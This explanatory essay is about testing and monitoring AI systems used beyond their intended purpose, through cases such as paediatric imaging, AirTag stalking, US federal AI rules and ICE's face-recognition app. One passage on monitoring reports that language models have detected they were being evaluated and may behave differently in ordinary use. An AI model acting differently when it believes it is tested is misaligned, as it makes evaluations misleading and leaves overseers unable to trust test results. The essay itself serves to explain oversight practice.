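# Testing and Monitoring AI Systems Used Beyond Their Intended Purpose

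## What counts as use beyond the intended purpose, and what testing can show

An AI system's intended purpose is the use its maker specifies, including the setting and conditions. A program that finds lung nodules, for example, might be intended to help a radiologist read chest scans of adults in a hospital. Using it to read children's scans, or to read scans without a radiologist, would go beyond that purpose. Such use is sometimes careless or malicious, but much of it is sensible, since makers seldom foresee every worthwhile use. In every case, people are relying on the system in a situation other than the one its maker tested it for.

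Regulators commonly ask for testing before release and monitoring after it, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) extended both to unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use". The provider and the deployer do most of this work. The provider develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its own work. Unplanned uses often escape testing because only the provider knows how the system works and which tests it passed, and only the deployer knows what it is currently doing.

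Many sectors also have their own rules or technical norms, called domain-specific standards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe several for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, such as when a car encounters a road its software cannot interpret.

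### Four kinds of unintended use

The clearest case is using a system for a new task. For example, a firm buys software to rank job applicants, and later uses it to rank its own staff and decide whom to lay off. The software still produces a ranking, but nobody has checked whether that ranking is related to how well existing employees do their jobs.

Sometimes the task stays the same but the population or setting changes. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult imaging AI on children's scans without adapting it. All but two reported worse performance. For lung nodules, sensitivity (the share of real nodules the software found) was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. The AI performed worst on children aged two and under across every type of task.

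Foreseeable misuse, a term the EU AI Act also defines, is use outside the intended purpose that the maker could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a maker sells the nodule finder as a second reader, to be run after a radiologist has looked at the scan. Sooner or later, a tired radiologist with forty scans left will run the software first and check only the areas it marks. This is foreseeable misuse even though the radiologist means no harm, because anyone who has worked in a hospital could have warned the maker about it.

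In deliberate abuse, someone tries to make the system do what its maker never wanted. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within a day users had it posting racist abuse. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite Tay as an example of unintended use that emerges only after release.

These kinds overlap, but they require different evidence. For a new population, testers have to repeat the original test on new data, while a new task requires a new test because the original measured something else. To predict misuse, testers have to watch real people use the system, and to predict abuse they have to attack it themselves (red-teaming).

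The software itself may look the same when its use changes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the EU's AI law, uses a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a system's technical function (its core operation), its use function (what users can do with it) and its social function (the role it comes to play in society). The applicant-ranking software has the same technical function when an employer uses it to pick people to lay off, so an inspector who read only the code would not notice the change.

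This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, which has no single intended purpose to exceed. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can draft a letter, debug a program or discuss a symptom, and its maker sells it for none of these in particular. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same model in vastly different ways, so a single score for something like toxic output must be interpreted carefully before it is applied to either group. An auditor may also want to judge the model only on use "within reason", and then has to decide what that means.

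A provider's terms of service set one boundary by listing forbidden uses, but it is weakly enforced. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that workshop participants said many organisations do not monitor for violations, even where outsiders can retrain a model to produce child sexual abuse material. A deployer sets a firmer boundary by building the model into a product with a narrower job, which gives the product an intended purpose that the underlying model lacks.

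### Why a test result does not carry over

Pre-deployment testing measures a system's performance and harms before anyone relies on it. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses the term "external validity" for whether the results hold outside the test conditions. Simple arithmetic can show how external validity fails even when the system works exactly as it did in the laboratory.

Take a detector, meaning any system that raises an alarm when it judges a case positive. Its sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases in which it raises the alarm. Its specificity is the share of truly negative cases in which it stays quiet. Let the sensitivity be 90% and the specificity 95%. Whoever receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is right. That is the positive predictive value, for which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational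 Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Counting 10,000 cases gives the same answer with less algebra:

| | 20% of cases positive | 1% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive cases | 2,000 | 100 |
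| Correct alarms (90% of those) | 1,800 | 90 |
| Truly negative cases | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of those) | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1,800 / 2,200 ≈ 82% | 90 / 585 ≈ 15% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Its alarms are worth acting on in a ward where one patient in five has the condition, but in a population where one person in a hundred has it, more than five alarms in six are false.

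This example is optimistic because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, treats them as stable only across similar settings and study populations, whereas Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable features of a test. Use beyond the intended purpose often involves different settings or populations. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, one heart-rhythm detector had a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 99.3% on one dataset, and 99.2% and 89.7% on another. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* examined the age problem further. Researchers trained models on adult X-rays to spot an enlarged heart, then ran them on healthy children. Below the age of 11, the models gave more false alarms the younger the child was, and correcting for image contrast and quality did not solve the problem.

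A detector may also need a different setting for a new purpose. Most detectors compute a score and raise the alarm above a cut-off chosen for a particular use. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer measure based on a blood test and prostate volume. At a cut-off of 0.08, it catches 98% of significant cancers but clears only 16% of men without one. At 0.15, it catches 72% and clears 57%. The low cut-off makes sense for a doctor who is deciding on a biopsy and must not miss a cancer, but it would be a terrible basis for deciding who gets surgery.

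### Rare failures and the 3/n bound

Could testers simply test more widely? For rare failures the numbers are against them.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per 1,000 uses at that confidence level. A million uses at that rate would produce an expected 3,000 failures. This figure is the failure rate times the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate that certifying a failure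 rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs, all without a failure.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial patient has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. A subgroup has fewer tests, so its bound is higher. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests involved children, the bound for children is 3/50, or 6%. For a use that nobody tested, n is zero, so the rule gives no bound.

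The bound also holds only if the tests are drawn independently from real use. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a small safety monitor with a fault that can appear only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of its ordinary traffic. Under that traffic, the monitor is right at least 99.4% of the time. That figure no longer applies if users' inputs mostly exceed 50, even though the code is the same. Their guarantee assumes exact knowledge of how people use the program, which a provider lacks when the use is unplanned.

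Rao and colleagues cite cases in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, so models may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, even test questions copied word for word from real users would not give a fair sample of their behavior.

### What monitoring adds, and what it needs

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing measurement of performance, use and harm after release. Its main advantage is that it covers actual use, intended or not. It can detect drift, a change over time in the incoming data or in how the data relate to the right answer. It can also reveal new kinds of requests and users (participants in NIST's workshops mentioned children and elder care) and record incidents that no tester imagined.

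Monitoring cannot replace testing, because the people it observes are already exposed to the failures, and it can be slow. *Available Guardrails* (2026) deals with systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, 18.18% of the official test requests fell outside the system's scope, compared with 6.25% in the evaluation pool. Monitoring can at least detect that kind of change, because it appears in the requests. When the requests looked the same but the right answers shifted by 2.5%, monitoring detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

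Monitoring depends on logs, which have to be planned before release. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later. Exposure means how much the system was used, and without it nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which record a failure, but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss, can lead to dangerously optimistic safety claims even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

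Logs record what the system did, but checking whether it was right takes outcome data, which often arrive late, are expensive to collect or never come. A company that releases changes on test scores alone makes this problem worse, because it stops collecting the real-world results that would reveal when its scores are no longer predictive. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) addresses this situation and proposes putting a random share of those releases through a live experiment anyway.

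Even good outcome data settle little unless people agree on what counts as failure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in US criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer, working from the same data, replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

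The data may also be held by the wrong party. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know how people use it unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on what its customers report. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, calls for closer coordination between providers and deployers for this reason. Outside researchers can usually only send inputs and read outputs, but they and ordinary users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

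Finally, a warning has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave the hazard unchanged. Participants in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was detected. Automatic limits on what a system may do can block some harmful actions without waiting for a person. Repair is harder because a live system has to be fixed quickly, which Vadlamani and colleagues note rules out retraining the whole model. A deployer who discovers an unsafe use may therefore have to restrict it or switch the system off, and needs to decide beforehand who can give that order.

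## The White House Blueprint of 2022

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper with five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. The first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", covers testing and monitoring, including developers' responsibilities when systems are used beyond their intended purpose. The others cover discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint covers "automated systems" in general, so some of its examples are devices that few people would call AI.

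### Demonstrate or mitigate

Under the principle, systems should undergo pre-deployment testing, risk identification and mitigation, and ongoing monitoring to demonstrate that they are "safe and effective based on their intended use". Developers should also mitigate unsafe outcomes, "including those beyond the intended use", and follow the standards of their sector.

Under the Blueprint, therefore, somebody must show that a system works and is safe for its intended use, but the only duty for other uses is to reduce harm. The maker of a program that detects lung nodules in adults would need evidence that it works in adults. For children, a safeguard might be enough, such as a warning label or a lock that rejects their scans.

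There is a good case for this difference. A demonstration requires a defined task, a population and a measure of success, and an open-ended list of other uses provides none of these. A duty to demonstrate safety in every possible use would keep every system off the market because nobody could meet it. Proof of effectiveness is also the wrong requirement for malicious uses, such as stalking someone with a tracking device, because the device should not work well for that purpose.

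If developers find that a system unintentionally endangers people, the Blueprint says that nobody should use it until they can mitigate the risk. Designers should also protect people from "unintended, yet foreseeable, uses or impacts". High-impact risks should get proportionate attention, but the Blueprint doesn't specify how much harm may remain after mitigation.

The lighter duty for unintended uses is much harder to defend once such a use becomes routine. If a hospital runs the nodule program on every child it scans, those children depend on it as much as the adults do, and they need evidence that it works on children, not just a warning label. The Blueprint supports requiring that evidence only if "intended use" includes what the deployer intends, and OSTP did not settle whose intention counts. The most sensible reading is that an organisation that adopts a new use makes it an intended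 one and must therefore show that it is safe. Under that reading, the lighter duty covers only uses that no responsible organisation has chosen.

### A tag for lost keys

One of the Blueprint's examples is a device for finding lost items that stalkers used to follow their victims. OSTP did not name the device, but the news reports it cited are about Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in April 2021. In *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*, a ruling in a lawsuit over stalking, Chhabria (2024) described the AirTag as a small, affordable tracker that reports its location to its owner's phone. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) explains that it works so well because any nearby device in Apple's Find My network can relay its position. An owner can use this to find a wallet on the other side of town, and someone who has slipped a tag into another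 person's handbag can use it to track that person.

Apple wrote in *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) that it designed AirTag for finding personal belongings, "not to track people or another person's property". The White House described phone alerts as something Apple added after release, but by Apple's account the original design included a warning system. WIRED's *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers*, an opinion piece from May 2021, fits Apple's account better, because it criticized Apple for protecting only iPhone users and leaving out billions of people with Android phones. The dispute is therefore about whether the protection at launch was enough.

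### What each expectation would have required

The White House wanted developers to consult the public early, including communities a system may affect and experts on the subject, civil rights and privacy. A company may keep consultation confidential before a launch, but it should record the concerns raised and reconsider the system in response. For the tag, this would have meant asking organisations that help abuse victims how a controlling partner might use it. Fortune (2022) reported that Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted Apple would have made the same choices if it had consulted "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse". According to MacRumors, internal documents from the *Hughes* lawsuit show that Apple acknowledged it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping.

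The Blueprint calls for testing in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, covering the people who operate the system as well as the software. A deployment that differs materially from another may need new tests. This expectation is most relevant when a system is used on a new population or in a new setting. It fits another of the White House's examples, in which hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model that fell short of its designer's claims in an independent study.

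A realistic test of the tag would have staged a stalking, with a volunteer going about a normal week with a hidden tag while researchers recorded whether a warning arrived and how long it took. They would then have repeated the test with a volunteer who had an Android phone, one who had no smartphone, and one who lived with the person doing the tracking. These tests would have been inexpensive, and several journalists ran their own tracking experiments after the launch.

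The White House also wanted testers to compare a system with the procedure it would replace, and to treat existing human performance as the minimum the system must reach before release and maintain afterwards. That makes sense for a program that reads scans, because radiologists already read them, but it is harder to apply to misuse. For the tag, the nearest equivalent is how easily a stalker could follow someone before it existed. The tag fails that comparison if it made covert tracking cheaper and easier, as a critic quoted in Digital Trends said it did.

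The White House Blueprint specifically asks developers to identify risks to people who never use the system and risks from purposeful misuse. A stalking victim faces both. The victim did not buy the tag or agree to any terms of service, and may own nothing made by Apple. The internal documents that MacRumors describes show that Apple knew its safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". Under the Blueprint, Apple should then have measured the remaining risk where possible and matched its effort to the severity of that risk. It could have started with a written estimate of how many likely victims carried phones that could not detect the tag.

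Monitoring should continue for the system's whole life and include harm assessments, recalibration when conditions change, and human checks on any automated monitoring. It should also test whether the system's outputs are accurate, since an operator may believe a wrong one. The operator should have a fallback, meaning an earlier working version to return to. Before launch, Apple would have had to plan how to gather reports from victims and police, and how to learn of alerts that never came. The second task is harder because a victim who gets no warning has nothing to report. A fallback is of limited use for hardware. Apple can change the timing of alerts with a software update, but it cannot replace a speaker that a stalker has removed.

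Specific people or units should be responsible for all of this before deployment, and they should be senior enough to decide quickly on resources, incident response and rollback. The White House also thought an independent ethics review appropriate in some cases. For Apple, the question was whether anyone representing potential victims had the authority to delay the launch until Android phones could detect the tag.

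The Blueprint calls for companies to give independent evaluators, such as researchers, journalists and auditors, access to the version that is ready for release. Companies should not be able to revoke that access without good reason. They should also publish regular reports in plain language, covering the consultation, the risks, the test results with error rates for each demographic group, and the monitoring. If a company cannot publish a report, the White House wanted the information to go to oversight bodies instead. For the tag, the most useful figures would have been the share of staged stalkings that set off an alert and the typical delay, listed by type of phone.

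The principle also covers unplanned uses of data. Data collected for one purpose can do harm when used for another, so sensitive records, such as those from criminal justice, need extra oversight before anyone reuses them.

Finally, the people who test and monitor a system must be able to conclude that it should not be deployed or should be removed from use, both of which the Blueprint lists as possible outcomes. For Apple's AirTag, the evidence supports a delay better than a ban. Apple could point to real benefits, including a parent who recovered a child's lost medicine, and waiting for alerts on Android would only have postponed those benefits. But because the Blueprint sets no threshold for acceptable risk, Apple could have followed every step, judged the remaining risk tolerable and launched the AirTag on the same day it actually did.

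### What happened after the launch

In February 2022 Apple announced that anyone setting up a tag would see a message that tracking people without consent is a crime in many regions and that police can ask for the owner's identity. Apple also planned earlier alerts, a louder sound, and a feature showing victims the distance and direction to a hidden tag. Victims would also get a phone message whenever a tag near them made its sound, in case someone had tampered with the speaker.

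According to the same announcement, people were already getting warnings because they had borrowed a relative's keys or because someone had left AirPods in the car. As with any detector, sounding the alert sooner will probably catch more stalkers but also cause more false alarms like these.

Stronger alerts also made the tag worse at tracking stolen property, which many buyers wanted it to do, because an alert that warns a stalking victim also warns a thief. Gruber (2022) concluded that the tag could not both track stolen property and protect people from stalking, and that Apple had chosen the latter. Neither stalking nor tracking stolen property was part of the tag's intended purpose.

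The gap that WIRED had pointed out took longer to close. In May 2024, three years after the launch, Apple (2024) and Google (2024) announced a shared specification that lets both iPhones and Android phones alert users when an unknown Bluetooth tracker is moving with them. The alerts work on iOS 17.5 and on Android 6.0 and later. Five other manufacturers, including Motorola and Chipolo, committed to making future tags compatible, and Apple and Google said they would keep working with the Internet Engineering Task Force on an official standard.

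It is unclear how much these measures have helped. In 2022 Apple called misuse rare. MacRumors reports that the company received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024. That count can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many tags were in use. It also ends just before the cross-platform alerts arrived, so it can't be used to judge whether they worked. Regular public reports of the kind the White House wanted might have settled how common misuse was and whether the alerts worked.

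Evidence about the use of AirTags for stalking is coming out in lawsuits against Apple. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to let the *Hughes* plaintiffs sue as three nationwide classes, according to Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026). More than 30 people then filed individual suits. They object to a delay of four to eight hours before an alert arrives, which they say was originally 72 hours. Sellers on eBay also offer tags modified to be silent.

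AppleInsider's *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple* (2026) describes a new complaint from an Oregon plaintiff who says she never received a warning. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) covers another suit, over alerts that someone can turn off with the iPhone's passcode, which an abusive partner may well know. No court has ruled on these allegations. Mendes (2026), in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*, reported that an accessory maker withdrew a product for silencing AirTags in October 2026 after critics pointed out that it could be used for stalking. No test in 2021 could have covered a product that did not yet exist, which is a good argument for monitoring a system throughout its life.

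### Status and objections

The legal disclaimer in the White House's *About this Document* states that the Blueprint is not US government policy, requires no one to comply and creates no right enforceable in court. OSTP also accepted that some of the principles might not suit law enforcement or national security, and expected sectors such as health diagnostics to need their own guidance. The text is now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, marked as historical material "frozen in time".

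Alan Pelz-Sharpe, founder of the market analysis firm Deep Analysis, complained that the Blueprint was unenforceable. In TechTarget's *AI Bill of Rights blueprint lacks enforceability*, he predicted that government departments might adopt some of it over time, but saw no reason to trust technology companies to regulate themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, in effect replied that stating expectations was an important step in itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that federal agencies were likely to follow the administration's lead despite the disclaimer.

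Both predictions about government came true. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) traces a later executive order and its associated guidance for federal agencies back to the Blueprint. Pelz-Sharpe's objection still applies to private companies, because nothing in the Blueprint could have made Apple delay a product.

Other critics found the text too vague. Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, wrote to OSTP in January 2023 that the Blueprint conflicted with a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, even on how to define AI. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* quotes their letter. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, replied that the two did not conflict because the Blueprint does not define AI and covers the broader set of automated systems, according to FedScoop's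 *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*.

That reply deals with the definitions but does not address a more serious complaint. An unnamed expert in FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* objected that the Blueprint fails to distinguish the companies that create AI systems from those that deploy them. OSTP mostly addressed "entities responsible for the development or use" of a system, as though they were one party. This hardly matters for the tag, because Apple makes the device and runs the network. But the distinction is very important when a hospital buys a program and uses it on new patients, because the developer and the hospital can each interpret the duty to test as the other's.

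OSTP answered the charge of vagueness by saying it meant the expectations as a blueprint for more detailed standards in each sector. Oesterling and colleagues agreed that practitioners often lacked detailed guidance and tried to supply some. They pointed to participatory design for consultation, and to training methods that make a model more robust to hostile inputs or to data unlike its training data. They also wanted outside auditors to consider applications that the developer never tested. For generative AI they went further and called on developers to consider "all of these potential downstream use cases before deployment", which nobody could literally do for a model with no single purpose.

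The complaint that the Blueprint is burdensome is partly about its vagueness. FedScoop reported warnings from AI experts that unspecific frameworks could chill innovation, and its unnamed expert thought some companies might hold back new technology. OSTP responded that strong safety rules have left car manufacturers free to innovate, and that many of the Blueprint's expectations mirror what developers already do. Because the Blueprint is voluntary, it imposes few burdens directly, so the objection applies more strongly to any binding rule that copies its wording. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services similarly thought the definitions would really matter once they created legal requirements or liability.

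Some employers had the opposite reaction. In *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022), the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, found no "groundbreaking solutions" in the Blueprint and thought its impact remained to be seen.

### The NIST framework

Lucas and Comer preferred the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary and which NIST released in January 2023 under a mandate from Congress. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) organises risk management into four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibilities and policies across the organisation, "map" establishes the context of a system and its risks, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them.

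The two documents overlap heavily, but OSTP started from what the public should be able to expect, while NIST started from how an organisation can manage risk, whatever the sector or use. A company could use NIST's process to meet OSTP's expectations. Alondra Nelson, a White House science policy leader, called them "complementary frameworks" and said that NIST had been involved when OSTP wrote the Blueprint. The chairmen's criticism of the process was still fair, because NIST had held workshops and published several drafts for comment, which was more open than OSTP's year of collecting input.

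The framework has outlasted the Blueprint as a working document. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released a concept note in April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, praised that instruction before Congress. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

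The deletions do not change the four functions, but they do affect testing for unintended uses. Spreading misinformation is one of the more foreseeable misuses of a language model, and a company that follows the revised text may find nothing in it about checking for that misuse.

In November 2026, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, which presents findings from a workshop with more than 400 participants on managing AI incidents, including harms from misuse and malfunction. The report uses "SI", for super intelligence, because an executive order in September required the agency to adopt that term. Among the tasks for future work, it lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, which the Blueprint had left open four years earlier.

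## US federal agencies and a face-recognition app moved from the border to the street

The White House Blueprint was not binding, but US federal agencies do have binding rules for their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the first set in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

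OMB now presses agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept much of the earlier risk management. The Biden administration's memorandum had set stricter duties for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The new memorandum, M-25-21, merges the two into one category, "high-impact" AI. FAS, a science-policy organisation, found similar elements in both memoranda and described the new one as more flexible and agency-driven.

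Mobile Fortify, an app for immigration officers, has been a hard test of these rules. The government had used face matching to check travellers at the border, but with the app, officers can use it on anyone they meet in the street.

### When a change of use calls for new evidence

The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to high-impact uses of AI, so the same software can be subject to them in one office and not in another. OMB counts a use as high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health and safety. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including biometric identification in law enforcement and one-to-many identification in public places, which means comparing one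 person's face with many stored ones.

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It must cover the intended purpose, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
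3. Monitor performance and harm after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the system to interpret its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

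OMB covers use beyond the intended purpose under the term "significant modification". The term includes software updates and also changes in the conditions of use that make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. OMB specifically includes a significant change to the "context, scope, or intended purpose". The impact assessment must set out how the agency will reassess the system after such a change, so an agency may need new evidence even if the code is the same. Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the context of use.

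The agency making the change also decides whether it is significant, which is the weak point. An agency could avoid that decision by calling the new purpose a separate use, but it would gain little, because a new high-impact use needs its own test and assessment before deployment.

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". OMB gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance. M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices.

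### Pilots, waivers and reclassification

An agency that cannot meet the practices, or does not want to, has three legitimate ways to keep using a system.

The agency can run a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People who encounter the system should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. This exemption is reasonable because some evidence can only come from a small trial in real conditions. But OMB sets no maximum number of users or months, and the exemption would be easy to abuse if "limited" had no meaning.

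The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary with its justification.

Finally, an agency can decide that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact, which exempts that use from all seven practices. An official must document the decision for the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

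The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has reclassified many of its AI uses as not high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department listed as high-impact in January 2026, and 46 more that it had presumed to be high-impact but "determined not". For most of those 46, DHS argued that the AI supported a decision but was not its principal basis. One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS says its outputs are limited to standardised address data.

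That argument may be correct for a tool that tidies up addresses. But an agency can describe almost any tool as support for an officer's judgement, and the description becomes false as soon as the officer has little else to go on. The practice is older than M-25-21. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the department first classified 33% of its AI uses in 2024 as safety- or rights-impacting, then downgraded several tools used in immigration.

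### What happened at the deadline

The one-year deadline passed on 3 April 2026. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to ask what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The duty to stop therefore had some effect, although a completed field shows only that an agency reported a test and reveals little about the test's quality. NASA reported that it had the proper safeguards in place, yet its own inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review.

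The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well have been right, since an office assistant that drafts emails is hardly the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But these tools are general-purpose, and if a manager at the laboratory began asking Copilot which employees to promote, the use would be high-impact again. Under the new classification, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

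Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy had one of the only waivers, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department did not even classify as high-impact.

The departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. DHS had done better under the earlier rules, reporting in December 2024 that 24 of its 29 deployed safety- or rights-impacting uses already met the minimum practices of M-24-10 (DHS, 2024).

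The department published its update in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact uses. It had also retired a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond.

Other changes made the record less informative. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that "the file gets thinner" whenever DHS decides that a system is less risky than it first thought.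 A downgrade should require more explanation than a high-impact listing, because it removes the checks that might reveal a mistake.

### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE and CBP both belong to DHS. CBP checks people and goods at the border, while ICE enforces immigration law inside the country. CBP's Traveler Verification Service compares travellers' faces with government photographs, and the Mobile Fortify app connects officers' phones to that service.

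An officer photographs a person, and the app sends the picture to the CBP service. If the service finds no match, the officer can take contactless fingerprints with the phone and search for them in the government's largest biometric database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app then displays possible matches with biographical details, and can also show whether the person has an order of removal, the formal decision that allows the government to deport someone.

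ICE reports in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* that the app became operational on 20 May 2025. The Japanese company NEC supplies the technology to CBP, which owns and operates the matching models. User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* show that the app also links records from the State Department, the FBI and the states.

A border officer mostly needs to know whether a traveller is the person named in a passport, while an officer using Mobile Fortify on the street may start with no name and want to know who someone is and whether the government can deport them. In a border trial that ExecutiveGov described, signs in English and Spanish told US citizens that they could opt out of having their picture taken, but ICE gives people no opportunity to decline a Mobile Fortify scan. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including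 those that match nobody.

Illinois and Chicago sued over the app and other enforcement practices in January 2026, in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). They argue that DHS abandoned its earlier limits when it took biometric tools from ports of entry to city streets. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that the policy documents the plaintiffs cite let agents scan anyone they "encounter", as well as that person's associates, without individual suspicion. These are one side's claims, but WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, based on a review of government records, also concluded that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. It also found that DHS approved the app only after dropping its own privacy rules.

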